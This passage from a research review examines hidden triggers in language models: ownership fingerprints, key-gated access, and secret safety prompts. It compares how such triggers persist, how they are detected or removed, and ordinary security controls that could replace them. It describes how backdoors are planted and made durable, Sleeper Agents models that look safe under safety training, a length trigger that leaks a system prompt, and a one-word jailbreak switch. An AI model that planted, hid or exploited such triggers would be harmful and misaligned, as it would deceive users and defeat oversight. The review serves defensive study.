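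But the team also trained the model on the same kind of web text without triggers, as a control. On Llama-3.1-8B, all eight behaviours still worked afterwards, including the clustered ones. Density therefore mattered when training attacked a related trigger, but not during a short course of ordinary training, where Li and Kim's account predicts that clustered behaviours will fade.

Research on how triggers work inside a network gives mixed support for the idea of overlap. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* cites *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) for the finding that language-switching triggers largely use the same attention heads that the model normally uses to choose a language. This supports Li and Kim's view that clustered behaviours share machinery with normal output. However, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies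 a nine-token Latin trigger that switches Gaperon-8B from English to French, and finds that in the middle layers the trigger's signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that normally represents French. Two behaviours can therefore produce the same kind of text but be partly separate inside the model. Both papers study only language switching in the Gaperon family.

### Other explanations

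The three methods also differ in how they were trained. In Li and Kim's re-test, SudoLM learned from preference pairs with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.000001. BackdoorAlign used ordinary fine-tuning with a rate fifty times higher, on a chat model that already refused harmful requests. The fingerprint and SudoLM started from the base model, which had not been trained to refuse. A gate built from very small adjustments might be easier to undo, regardless of the rule it enforces.

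Methods also differ in whether they protect the owner when the trigger is present or when it is absent. The fingerprint and BackdoorAlign work when the trigger is present. Ordinary training data doesn't contain the secret trigger, so it rarely contradicts what the model should do when the trigger appears. SudoLM has to refuse when the key is absent, but the examples in Alpaca and Dolly all lack the key and train the model to answer. Password-locked models have the same weakness, which is why training on a few good answers without the password often brought back the hidden skill.

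This explanation doesn't rely on density or complexity, and it fits the three methods just as well. It also fits Bouger and colleagues' control experiment, in which text without triggers left all the triggered behaviours intact. But it can't explain why fingerprints planted with LoRA disappeared from two Llama models after ordinary fine-tuning.

The order of the training data also matters. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers taught a model a new behaviour and used text written by a Qwen model to preserve the trained model's other abilities. When they included this text from the start, the model kept both the behaviour and its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. When they added it only afterwards, the score recovered but the behaviour faded. These results come from separate runs, so the direction of the difference is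 more trustworthy than its size. Li and Kim later fine-tuned SudoLM on ordinary data without repeating the gate's examples, whereas BackdoorAlign's examples were repeated. That choice could explain some of the difference in persistence.

Backdoor4Good's high access scores are consistent with Li and Kim's account, even though SudoLM also controls access and did badly. The benchmark's access questions are all medical, so the model never has to separate restricted subjects from public ones. It only has to detect the label and print a fixed phrase, so the measured behaviour is sparse and the decision is single-level at most. On their account, a model should learn such a rule easily, and ten to twenty examples were often enough, compared with thousands for SudoLM's medical gate. But the task is also much easier than SudoLM's, which explains the result equally well without the account.

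Gemma learned safety perfectly and did worst on access control, which fits this explanation less well. If access control only requires a fixed phrase, it should have been among the strongest behaviours, and safety, which covers many possible refusals, should have been weaker.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would train four harmless behaviours into copies of the same model:

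| | The model checks only for the trigger | The model checks for the trigger and a medical question |
|---|---|---|
| **One fixed output** | It begins every answer with "Code 417" | It begins only medical answers with "Code 417" |
| **A broad class of outputs** | It answers everything in French | It answers only medical questions in French |

All four models would have the same trigger, questions, number of examples and loss, and a program could score the answers. The training data would include nearly correct triggers, so that each model had the same chance to learn the exact one. After training, the researchers would fine-tune every model on Dolly or code and test it at regular intervals.

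If density matters most, the two French behaviours should fade before the two "Code 417" behaviours. If complexity matters most, the two behaviours that depend on the subject should fade first. To test the third explanation, the researchers would also train a reversed version of each behaviour, which appears only when the trigger is absent. If ordinary training mainly damages what a model does without the trigger, all four reversed versions should fade sooner than the originals.

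That makes eight behaviours, each planted ten times to allow for chance. Backdoor4Good needed two and a half minutes per behaviour on Llama-3.1-8B, so at that rate the eighty runs would take less than three and a half hours on one processor. The later fine-tuning would take longer. The same models could then be tested with near-miss triggers and prefill attacks, because a behaviour that survives ordinary training may still be easy to set off or bypass.

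## Can outsiders find or remove a hidden behaviour?

Someone who deliberately tries to find or remove a hidden behaviour may succeed even if it survives ordinary fine-tuning. Proposals for protective triggers rely on what Li and Kim describe as an asymmetry, that a hidden behaviour is often easy to train into a model but hard to detect or remove without knowing the trigger. The ease of training is well supported, since a few minutes can be enough. How hard the behaviour is to detect or remove depends on who is looking and what access they have.

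Fingerprints rely most on the hidden behaviour being hard to remove, because someone who copies the model holds the weights and has a good reason to erase the evidence. BackdoorAlign's customers never hold the weights, so they can't run a removal tool. An attacker would want to remove SudoLM's refusals rather than the effect of its key, because the key unlocks answers and a model without it would refuse everyone.

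### The same tools work on both kinds of backdoor

Detection and removal tools are meant to clean models that an attacker has tampered with, but they target the link between a trigger and a behaviour regardless of who put it there. *Plato's Form* (2026) proposes cleaning as a managed service, used before a model is deployed. Such a service should leave clean models almost unchanged, so a company could sensibly use it on every model it downloads. If one of those models carried its publisher's fingerprint, the service might accidentally erase the fingerprint. The publisher could ask for an exception, but would probably have to reveal the secret trigger.

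An owner who shows that a protective trigger survives every known cleaning method also shows that a malicious trigger planted in the same way could survive them.

Some researchers study both positive backdoors and ways to remove backdoors. Li and Kim published a removal method in the same year as their critique of positive backdoors. Li and colleagues built the Backdoor4Good benchmark, and their team includes three of the four developers of CROW, a removal method that doesn't need the trigger.

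### Detecting replies that are too certain

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects hidden behaviours from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens it writes. Ordinary text has many points where several continuations would make sense, and the probability of the most likely token drops there. When a model recites a fixed reply it has memorised, there are almost no such points, so the probability stays high.

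The team attributes this to repetition. If an attacker alters 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three passes, the model is trained on the fixed reply 3,000 times but on each normal example only three times.

As the model writes, ConfGuard counts consecutive steps where the most likely token has a probability above 99%. If the count reaches ten, it flags the answer and stops it. This raises the average time per answer from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. A customer can also run ConfGuard on a commercial service that shows token probabilities.

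The team tested five kinds of trigger, from rare words to a Biblical writing style, on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The first figure in the table is the share of triggered replies that ConfGuard caught, and the second is the share of normal prompts that it wrongly flagged.

| Model | Social situations (SIQA) | General chat (UltraChat) | Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) |
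|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

These detection rates are very high, but the false alarms would be a problem in real use. Half of the test prompts contained a trigger, whereas a working service might see one in 10,000. With a false alarm rate of 5%, 10,000 prompts would produce about 500 false alarms and one correct detection. Someone would have to look through the flagged answers for a suspicious sentence.

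ConfGuard also detects a hidden reply only when someone sends the trigger, so it can't find a fingerprint before someone checks for it. But a company running a copied model could leave ConfGuard on and block the reply when the owner checks.

Wang and colleagues tested only malicious replies, all of them fixed texts such as a download command. The outputs of protective triggers resemble these texts to varying degrees. The last column of the next table is an estimate based on the form of each output, not a test result.

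| Protective use | Output when the trigger is present | Would ConfGuard be likely to flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, dialogue template | A fixed sentence ending in the Japanese word for hedgehog | Yes |
| Backdoor4Good, identity | A fixed identity label | Yes, if the label is at least ten tokens long |
| Backdoor4Good, style | A fixed friendly sentence, then a normal answer | Yes |
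| Backdoor4Good, access | A short fixed label, then a medical answer | Uncertain, because the label may be too short |
| Chain & Hash and Perinucleus fingerprints | A word or short phrase | No, because the reply is too short |
| BackdoorAlign | A safe answer in varying words | Only if many refusals share a long opening |
| SudoLM and password-locked models | A full answer to the question | No more often than an ordinary answer |

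Fixed protective replies appear less often in training than the malicious ones did. In Li and Kim's re-test, the "hedgehog" reply appeared only 24 times, once for each of eight secrets in each of three training passes. But fewer repetitions may still produce very confident replies, since Nasery and colleagues found unusually confident ones in five fingerprinting schemes. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) also supports ConfGuard's premise, because in its test on Llama 2 the probability of a fixed malicious reply approached 100% when the trigger was present.

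### Removing a behaviour without knowing the trigger

Someone who has copied a model's weights may be able to remove a hidden behaviour without finding its trigger. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes a way to break the link between an unknown trigger and its behaviour.

They began by asking where a model stores this link. They planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, then reversed parts of the resulting change in its weights. The model has 32 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Reversing the changes to the attention layers left the backdoor working. Reversing the changes to the feed-forward layers removed it, but only when this was done in at least 12 consecutive blocks. The backdoor also survived when they moved the changes from one block to another. The model therefore stores the link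 many times over, which helps explain why removing a few weights often fails to remove the backdoor.

Their removal method has five steps:

1. Make six copies of the suspicious model and train a different known backdoor into each, along with ordinary examples.
2. Train a twin of each copy on the same ordinary examples, without the backdoor.
3. Subtract each twin's weights from its partner's. Both started from the suspicious model, so its unknown backdoor largely cancels out, and the difference shows what planting a new one changes.
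4. Score every channel, a small unit within a feed-forward layer, by how strongly and consistently it changed.
5. Reset the highest-scoring channels to random values, then repair the model with about 200 ordinary examples.

If Δᵢⱼ is the change in channel j for pair i, the score is

sⱼ = average of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ over the six pairs + λ × average of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ)) over every two pairs i and k

The first part measures the size of the changes, and the second measures whether they point in the same direction, with λ = 0.01. In one test, ranking channels by size alone reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 10.3%, while ranking by direction alone left it at 77.0%. The combined score reduced it to 10.7% and preserved slightly more of the model's general ability.

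The next table shows how often the trigger still worked after different treatments, averaged over five kinds of attack. The averages correct two small arithmetic errors in the paper. Fine-tuning here means further training on 200 ordinary examples.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | No treatment | Fine-tuning | CROW | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.2% | 29.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
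| Hostile replies | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 52.4% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Refusals of normal requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.0% | 82.7% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| Refusals of normal requests | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 87.7% | 87.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% |

Resetting 3% of the feed-forward channels was enough to clean the smaller model. In one case, its score on school maths problems fell from 22.97 to 13.57 with the backdoor, then partly recovered to 17.63 after cleaning.

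The fine-tuning column seems to support the assumption that hidden behaviours are hard to remove, but the result depends on the settings. Li and Kim found that plain fine-tuning with a much higher learning rate also weakened a backdoor considerably. They suggest this explains part of CROW's original success.

Their method still requires some idea of the hidden behaviour. When they chose channels using practice backdoors that produced hostile replies, the treatment also worked on other triggers for hostile replies. On a trigger for refusals, it only reduced the success rate from 98.8% to 84.3%. Fingerprinting recipes are public, so someone who suspects a fingerprint could make a reasonable guess at its behaviour, but they might still choose the wrong kind of practice backdoor.

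Li and Kim didn't test the method on any protective backdoor. Their earlier evidence that a fingerprint survives attempts to remove it comes from pruning and fine-tuning, which were weaker treatments in this comparison, so we don't know whether it would resist stronger ones. Removing only some of the fingerprint's secrets might not be enough for someone who copied the model, because the owner can base a claim on those that still work.

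Other removal methods also work when the trigger is unknown. *Simulate and Eliminate* trains a stand-in for the trigger, then teaches the model to answer normally when the stand-in is present. *Backdoor Collapse* adds known backdoors to a compromised model. The old and new backdoors then gather in the same part of the model's internal activity, and further training removes them together. This reduced the backdoors' average success rate to 4.41%. The result fits Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing one trigger can disable others.

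### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors are hard to remove comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared and then act harmfully. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings and adversarial training, in which developers provoke unsafe behaviour and train the model to stop. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

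Those standard safety methods weren't designed to break an unknown link between a trigger and a behaviour. Li and Kim recreated a simple version of the attack in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger and a refusal as the hidden behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning slightly raised the attack's success rate, from 63.3% to 68.5%, while their own method reduced it to 8.4%. The result shows that surviving safety training is weak evidence that a backdoor will survive targeted removal. However, this was a small imitation, so the method may not work on Hubinger and colleagues' models.

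### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Some backdoors are impossible to detect by any practical method, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount.

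Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier h and treats part of each application as a message m and another part as a possible signature z:

output = the company's chosen answer, if z is a valid signature of m

output = h(m, z), otherwise

A signature-based backdoor can be added to any classifier, and someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing valid triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones, whereas anyone who sees SudoLM's key can reuse it. But someone with the weights might notice the signature checker, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

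The second construction stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data, but it applies only to simple networks with one hidden layer. The company uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer's weights. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

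Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network, with one extra layer, so that its outputs stay the same and further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. Backdoors based on signatures can therefore survive fine-tuning. Whether the second kind can be made equally durable is an open question.

The proofs don't establish that today's protective triggers in language models are undetectable. A developer could in principle attach a signature checker to a language model, but the second proof doesn't extend to networks with dozens of trained layers. Owners also plant protective triggers through training examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted this way can probably be detected from the weights.

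### What a trigger taught by examples can hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on triggers that a model learns from labelled examples. Training a model to recognise a trigger is itself a way to learn the rule that defines it. An investigator with the weights and an equally large set of labelled examples can therefore repeat the training and build a detector:

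h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

S is the set of examples, Train is the training procedure, and B checks whether the hidden behaviour appears for input x. If Train works for whoever plants the backdoor, it also works for the investigator. Nobody can use Train to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The hidden behaviour should appear when

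(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512

where the w values are secret and "mod" means the remainder after division. In the easy version, one secret weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the rule checks whether a single number is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. Kaneko trained four language models with 10,000 triggered examples in each version.

| Secret rule | Accuracy of the planted trigger | Accuracy of the investigator's reconstruction |
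|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would give 50%, so none of the models learned the hard rule. They memorised many of its training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

A fixed secret phrase is a far simpler rule than either of these, and seeing it used once may be enough to reveal it. The theorem assumes the investigator already has representative examples, and it doesn't address whether someone can detect or remove a backdoor.

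Kaneko also tried to obtain examples from the backdoored model, using an existing tool that searches for triggers. This worked for triggers made of up to eight required strings but became unreliable with nine or ten. However, the search started from the hidden reply, which outsiders wouldn't have if the owner used an unpublished one.

Kaneko points out that cryptographic backdoors avoid the limit because they don't rely on labelled examples alone. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built one by writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. An owner could perhaps use a similar method, instead of ordinary training, to protect a model.

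### Triggers in the position of the text

An inspector who searches for strange words may miss a trigger that isn't a word or phrase. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) trained models to misbehave when the input reached a certain length. Language models need information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and this information also reveals how long the text is.

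With only 90 altered examples, the trigger worked 91.4% of the time on average. To find out what the model was responding to, the team gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to set off the backdoor, and changed only the position numbers. When they added the same amount to every position, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 24.2% of the time, about as often as that answer would normally appear. Doubling the distances between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The model was therefore responding to how far apart the tokens appeared to be.

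A length trigger could also expose other secrets. Researchers taught a model to reveal its system prompt once a message reached 64 tokens. It revealed the prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and in every test at 67. If someone planted this behaviour in a model protected by BackdoorAlign, a long enough message could make it reveal the provider's hidden prompt.

Three existing defences performed poorly:

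- ONION deletes words that look out of place. It reduced the attack's success rate only from 100% to 90.5%, and only because the deletions made some texts too short.
- BAIT looks for suspicious target outputs and didn't find the backdoor.
- STRIP mixes other text into the prompt and checks whether the answer stays the same. It worked only when the added text pushed the prompt past the length limit.

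Wen and colleagues think triggers based on prompt length could be detected. An inspector can test prompts that have the same meaning but different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. This test is useful even when an owner has declared a protective trigger, because checking the training data for other strange phrases wouldn't rule out a second trigger based on length.

Length alone would make a poor access key, since any user could reach the minimum by typing more. The team also trained a trigger that required both the string "cf" and a minimum length. At first the model often responded to "cf" in shorter texts. It learned to require both conditions only after the team added more examples just below the minimum length.

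## Could ordinary security controls do the job instead?

A security engineer would probably try account checks, filters, encryption or trusted hardware before training a secret into a model. Li and Kim discuss the view that owners should use such controls instead of triggers because the controls can give stronger guarantees. They reply that some owners will still choose triggers because of cost, ease of deployment or compatibility. Whether those reasons hold depends on what the ordinary controls cost and where they work.

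### Accounts, separate models and filters

A service with customer accounts can check each customer's permissions before passing a question to the model. The check depends on the account, not the text of the question, so clever wording can't change the result. The service can also cancel one customer's access without affecting anyone else.

The account identifies the user, but something still has to decide which questions are restricted. Liu and colleagues considered two alternatives to SudoLM and rejected both. The first was to keep separate models for experts and the public, which they argued would be a burden because each version must meet general safety standards as well as the needs of its own users. The second was an external filter that chooses among a general model's answers. The model has no information about who is asking, so every answer may mix public and privileged knowledge.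 The filter might then reject them all, even if public knowledge was enough to answer the question.

A current product weakens both arguments. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore doesn't need to train two large models, but it must maintain the safeguards and vet applicants.

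Blocked users can still get an answer from another model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications automatically send flagged cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Developers who build directly on the model have to set up this fallback themselves.

Liu and colleagues were right that filters can block too much. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 blocked some tasks that were unlikely to be dangerous. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If the safeguards are just as robust, as Anthropic says, most of the requests that are no longer blocked were probably harmless.

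The safeguards can have little effect on other work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to the safeguards. They would affect a biologist far more, because they block most biology research tasks. All these figures come from Anthropic, and none measures how often a determined attacker gets past the filters.

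Filters are also easier to repair than a gate trained into the model. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block it. To fix a similar flaw in SudoLM, its owner would have to retrain the model itself.

Both filters and SudoLM work less well for individual facts, such as one employee's salary, because restricted and public questions can look almost identical. An engineer would usually keep such facts out of the weights and store them in a database that checks the user's account before releasing a record, so the model never receives, and can't reveal, facts the user isn't allowed to see.

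Ordinary controls could also replace much of Identity Lock, which protects a fine-tuned model after its API key leaks. The company can cancel the key as soon as it discovers the leak, though a secret wake phrase might still help before then.

### Encrypted weights and trusted hardware

Account checks don't help an owner whose customers run the model on their own machines. The owner can encrypt the weights, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls that computer can then copy them from memory. Some cryptographic methods compute directly on encrypted data, but Li and Kim describe cryptographic protection as costly and complex to combine with large language models.

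Trusted hardware keeps the weights protected while the model runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe three guarantees:

- **Confidentiality:** the hardware encrypts the protected memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has.
- **Integrity:** the hardware detects any tampering with that memory.
- **Attestation:** the hardware signs a record of the software it loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check what is running.

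An owner could send a customer encrypted weights, ask for the signed record, and release the decryption key only if the record shows approved software. The customer could then use the model without being able to copy it. Authority Backdoor uses training for a similar purpose, but its method greatly reduces the model's accuracy. Trusted hardware leaves the model unchanged but makes it run more slowly.

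Measurements of that slowdown vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 processors produced 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode. The loss shrank when the processor handled more requests at once or longer inputs.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured a larger slowdown on a single H100. The average wait for the first token rose by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report losses in total output of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the slower speed. Relative to normal speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. Qwen3, the larger model, also reached its maximum output at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

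Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode slowed NVIDIA's newer B200 processors by 1% to 3% with carefully configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard software. They attribute much of the difference to how the software sends work to the processor. Submitting a command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 in normal mode, because the hardware encrypts the connection.

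They then simulated one step of text generation, which needed about 181 commands:

| How the software sends the commands | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds |
| Recorded in advance and sent together | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds |

Sending the commands together removed nearly all the extra time. The measured delay per command accounts for only about 2,200 of the 3,700 extra microseconds in the first row, so other delays probably contributed. Training on eight processors was 10% to 13% slower, which matters if customers want to fine-tune the model inside the protected environment.

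Attestation itself may add little delay. In tests of *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that manages attestation, this step did not slow a Llama model beyond the slowdown from running it on a confidential machine.

These studies measure speed and don't test security. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, assume the protection works. Wang, Waqas and Smith ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, turned off. An owner would need separate evidence that the hardware can withstand a customer who has it on site and can tamper with the chips.

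Trusted hardware also doesn't stop customers from trying to bypass refusals or train another model on the answers. Services have other defences against this copying. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reported that techniques now used in Fable 5.2 reduced the amount of data copiers collected by 90% to 99%.

### Open control tokens

For safety, an owner could use a public switch instead of a hidden one. Tan, Huang and Li (2025) arrived at this idea by studying an attack in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They added one word, such as "xylophone", to the end of some harmful questions and trained models to answer those questions with only "Sure". They also trained the models to refuse an equal number of harmful questions without the word, and the rest of the training data was harmless.

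The training data contained no harmful answers, but the trigger word still worked as a switch. After training on more than about 50 examples with the word, a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to about 80% of new harmful questions that ended in it and less than 15% of those without it. GPT-3.5 nearly always wrote "Sure" and stopped.

Tan and colleagues suggest using the same effect openly. A developer would reserve documented tokens for modes such as "tool on" or "read only" and train the model to enter each mode when its token appears. The software would also enforce a fixed output format by blocking, at every step, any next token that breaks it.

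Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files. In read-only mode, the format could include a command to open a file but none to delete one. The agent then couldn't issue a valid delete command, even if a malicious document led it to try. Most of the security comes from the software outside the model, and the token mainly helps the model behave sensibly within the limits. Tan and colleagues do not test the design.

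Their results suggest that teaching a model to comply with ordinary requests when it sees such a token might also make it comply with harmful ones. When they removed all harmful questions from the training data, the trigger still raised the small Llama model's rate of harmful answers from about 5% to 20%. A developer would therefore need to test how the model responds to harmful requests in every mode.

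Publishing a control gives up some protection, because users can type a public token themselves and customers can put it in their fine-tuning data to teach the model to ignore it. A service can prevent both by removing reserved tokens from everything users submit, but it can't filter the inputs of someone who has the weights and runs the model themselves.

The risk also depends on what the token does. Public tokens suit restrictions better than permissions, because an unlocking token gives a user extra permissions while a read-only token only restricts that user's own session. Publishing the tokens lets customers and outside auditors test them without learning a secret.

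BackdoorAlign's hidden prompt restricts the model, so a public token could replace it if the provider removed that token from uploaded fine-tuning data. The change would do little harm, since a readable prompt worked almost as well as a random one. Defences that use no trigger may make even a public token unnecessary.

### Secrecy in the key alone

Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard rule in cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Methods become public through papers, former employees and reverse engineering, and replacing a whole system is expensive, while a key should be easy to replace.

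Modern encryption follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Anyone can read how the standard methods work, but they still need the key to open an encrypted file. The principle requires a key that is hard to guess, like SudoLM's, but such a key isn't enough if an attacker can succeed without it.

The next table applies the principle to the main protective triggers. It assumes that the attacker knows the method but not the secret.

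| Trigger | What the attacker can still do | What the owner must do if the secret leaks |
|---|---|---|
| SudoLM's key | Get restricted answers through other prompts | Retrain the model and give every user a new key |
| Password on a locked skill | Unlock the skill by fine-tuning on a few good answers | Retrain the lock |
| BackdoorAlign's hidden prompt | Weaken the protection with a rival trigger | Fine-tune each customer's model again |
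| Instructional Fingerprinting's secrets | Set off the reply with new gibberish in the published template | Plant new secrets, which won't reach existing copies |
| Chain & Hash's questions | Block the replies while running a copied model | Plant new questions, which won't reach existing copies |

None of these triggers fully meets the principle. Chain & Hash comes closest, because knowing the method doesn't help anyone falsely claim ownership if the judge requires all ten answers to match. However, that knowledge still helps a host hide a copied model. Perinucleus fingerprints have the same weakness, although thousands of spare secrets make a leak less damaging.

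An open control token has no secret to leak. Its security depends on who can insert it, and the service can restrict that with ordinary software.

### Where a trigger still adds something

For access control and safety, the owner usually runs the service and can use accounts, filters, output formats or better training instead of a trigger. A trigger might still be an extra layer that is easy to add, but those controls are stronger. If customers run the model themselves, trusted hardware can protect the weights, provided the owner never releases a readable copy.

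Ordinary security controls no longer help once someone else has a readable copy of the model, whether the developer released the weights or they leaked. If someone then offers the copied model only as a query service, the developer can't inspect the service's weights, check its accounts or choose its hardware.

Attestation wouldn't solve this problem either. The host would have to provide a signed record, and someone hiding a copied model has little reason to do so. Even an accurate record might not help if it identifies the model by a hash of its weights, because any fine-tuning changes the hash.

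The publisher can still ask the model questions to check for a fingerprint planted before release. Unlike a trigger-free fingerprint, a planted one can also help show which model came first, if the publisher has a dated record of it. The expected replies can support a claim of copying, but their absence doesn't clear the host, who may have removed the fingerprint or blocked the replies.

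## Should hidden triggers be accepted as protection, and under what name?

A publisher who plants a fingerprint, or a provider who adds a secret safety prompt, gives people a model with a behaviour that most of them don't know about. Researchers disagree about whether a protective purpose justifies this and what to call it.

### The case for protective triggers

Li and colleagues, who built the Backdoor4Good benchmark, see a trigger as a neutral way to switch a behaviour on. An attacker can use one to make a model give false answers, but the same method lets an owner make it refuse dangerous requests. They argue that "intent and governance" decide whether the result is a threat or a safety feature. They also point out that people have steered language models with special inputs for years. For example, users of CTRL, a model from 2019, could set the style and content of a text with explicit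 codes, which they consider a kind of benign backdoor.

Protective triggers can also work with little data. Wang and colleagues based BackdoorAlign on the observation that attackers can plant a behaviour by altering as little as 1% of a large training set. A provider has a similar problem, because it has only a few safety examples to counter everything a customer uploads. The method also fits existing fine-tuning services.

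Liu and colleagues value the precision of a key, which, if it works, withholds sensitive facts only from people without permission. Erasing those facts from the model takes them away from everyone, including staff who need them. Li and colleagues imagine triggers as "control plugins" that an owner installs once, keeps through routine updates and could in principle move to similar models.

The claim of neutrality is sound, since the same training can plant protective or harmful behaviour. But intent matters less than Li and colleagues suggest. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes harmful behaviour that models learn by accident from their training data and show only in certain contexts. This behaviour is a threat even though nobody intended it. People can also misuse a trigger that was planted for protection.

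Governance matters more than the name, because it determines who can set, read, change and remove a trigger. Li and colleagues recommend their triggers for services that restrict edits to the system prompt, since competing instructions weaken the triggered behaviour, so much of the protection comes from that ordinary restriction. They don't propose specific rules for governing triggers. Their comparison with CTRL is also better support for open controls than for hidden ones, because CTRL's users knew about the codes.

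### Li and Kim's case against the label

Two months after Backdoor4Good appeared, Li and Kim (2026), in *Retire the “Positive Backdoor” Label*, made an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The word "positive" suggests that a hidden trigger is safe because its owner means well.
2. The mechanism is only a hidden link between a trigger and a behaviour. It can protect a model or expose it to attack.
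3. Whether the link protects anything depends on how well it resists attack, how long it lasts and whether anyone can verify it under realistic conditions.
4. SudoLM, Instructional Fingerprinting and BackdoorAlign all showed serious weaknesses when re-tested.
5. Researchers should therefore drop the label, and should presume that a protective claim is insecure until rigorous tests of all six properties support it.

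The opening premise is about how readers react, and Li and Kim give no evidence for it, such as a survey or an example of someone the label misled. Some researchers have claimed too much, as when Li and colleagues call their triggers "tamper-resistant" without having tested deliberate attacks, but they could have made the same mistake whatever name they used. Li and colleagues also write of "beneficial" backdoors, and Liu and colleagues write of "positive purposes", so dropping one phrase would achieve little if researchers kept the others.

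The demand for testing is much stronger, and it applies whatever the trigger is called. An owner can test a trigger thoroughly and still call it a "positive backdoor", or rename it without testing it at all.

However, a hidden trigger shouldn't have to do well on all six properties to be accepted as protection. SudoLM needs a lot of training data, which makes it inefficient and expensive but not insecure. Persistence matters little for a model that nobody will retrain.

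Li and Kim also set no pass marks, and they give nearly opposite ratings of the same method, so their list of properties is not yet a standard. In their paper, they rate BackdoorAlign good on effectiveness and persistence but poor on harmlessness and reliability. In their conference slides, they credit it with strengths in harmlessness and reliability but call it only moderate in effectiveness and persistence.

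### Are all backdoors malicious?

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the position paper as of early December 2026, but Li and Kim answer three opposing views in the paper itself.

One objection to protective backdoors is that backdoors are inherently malicious, and that accepting protective ones would make attacks easier. Li and Kim reply that moral labels mislead people, and that a neutral name makes it easier to define threats and set enforceable standards. Their reply counters the claim that backdoors are inherently malicious, since the same mechanism can help identify a stolen model. It does not address the worry about attacks, because a published method for making triggers last longer helps attackers whatever it is called.

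Researchers can try to limit such misuse through licences. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses harmless language-switching triggers to study where triggers act inside a network. Anyone who wants the accompanying analysis models must agree not to use them, or insights from them, to build models with harmful hidden behaviours. An attacker may ignore the licence. It also forbids only harmful behaviours, so it would still allow a hidden fingerprint.

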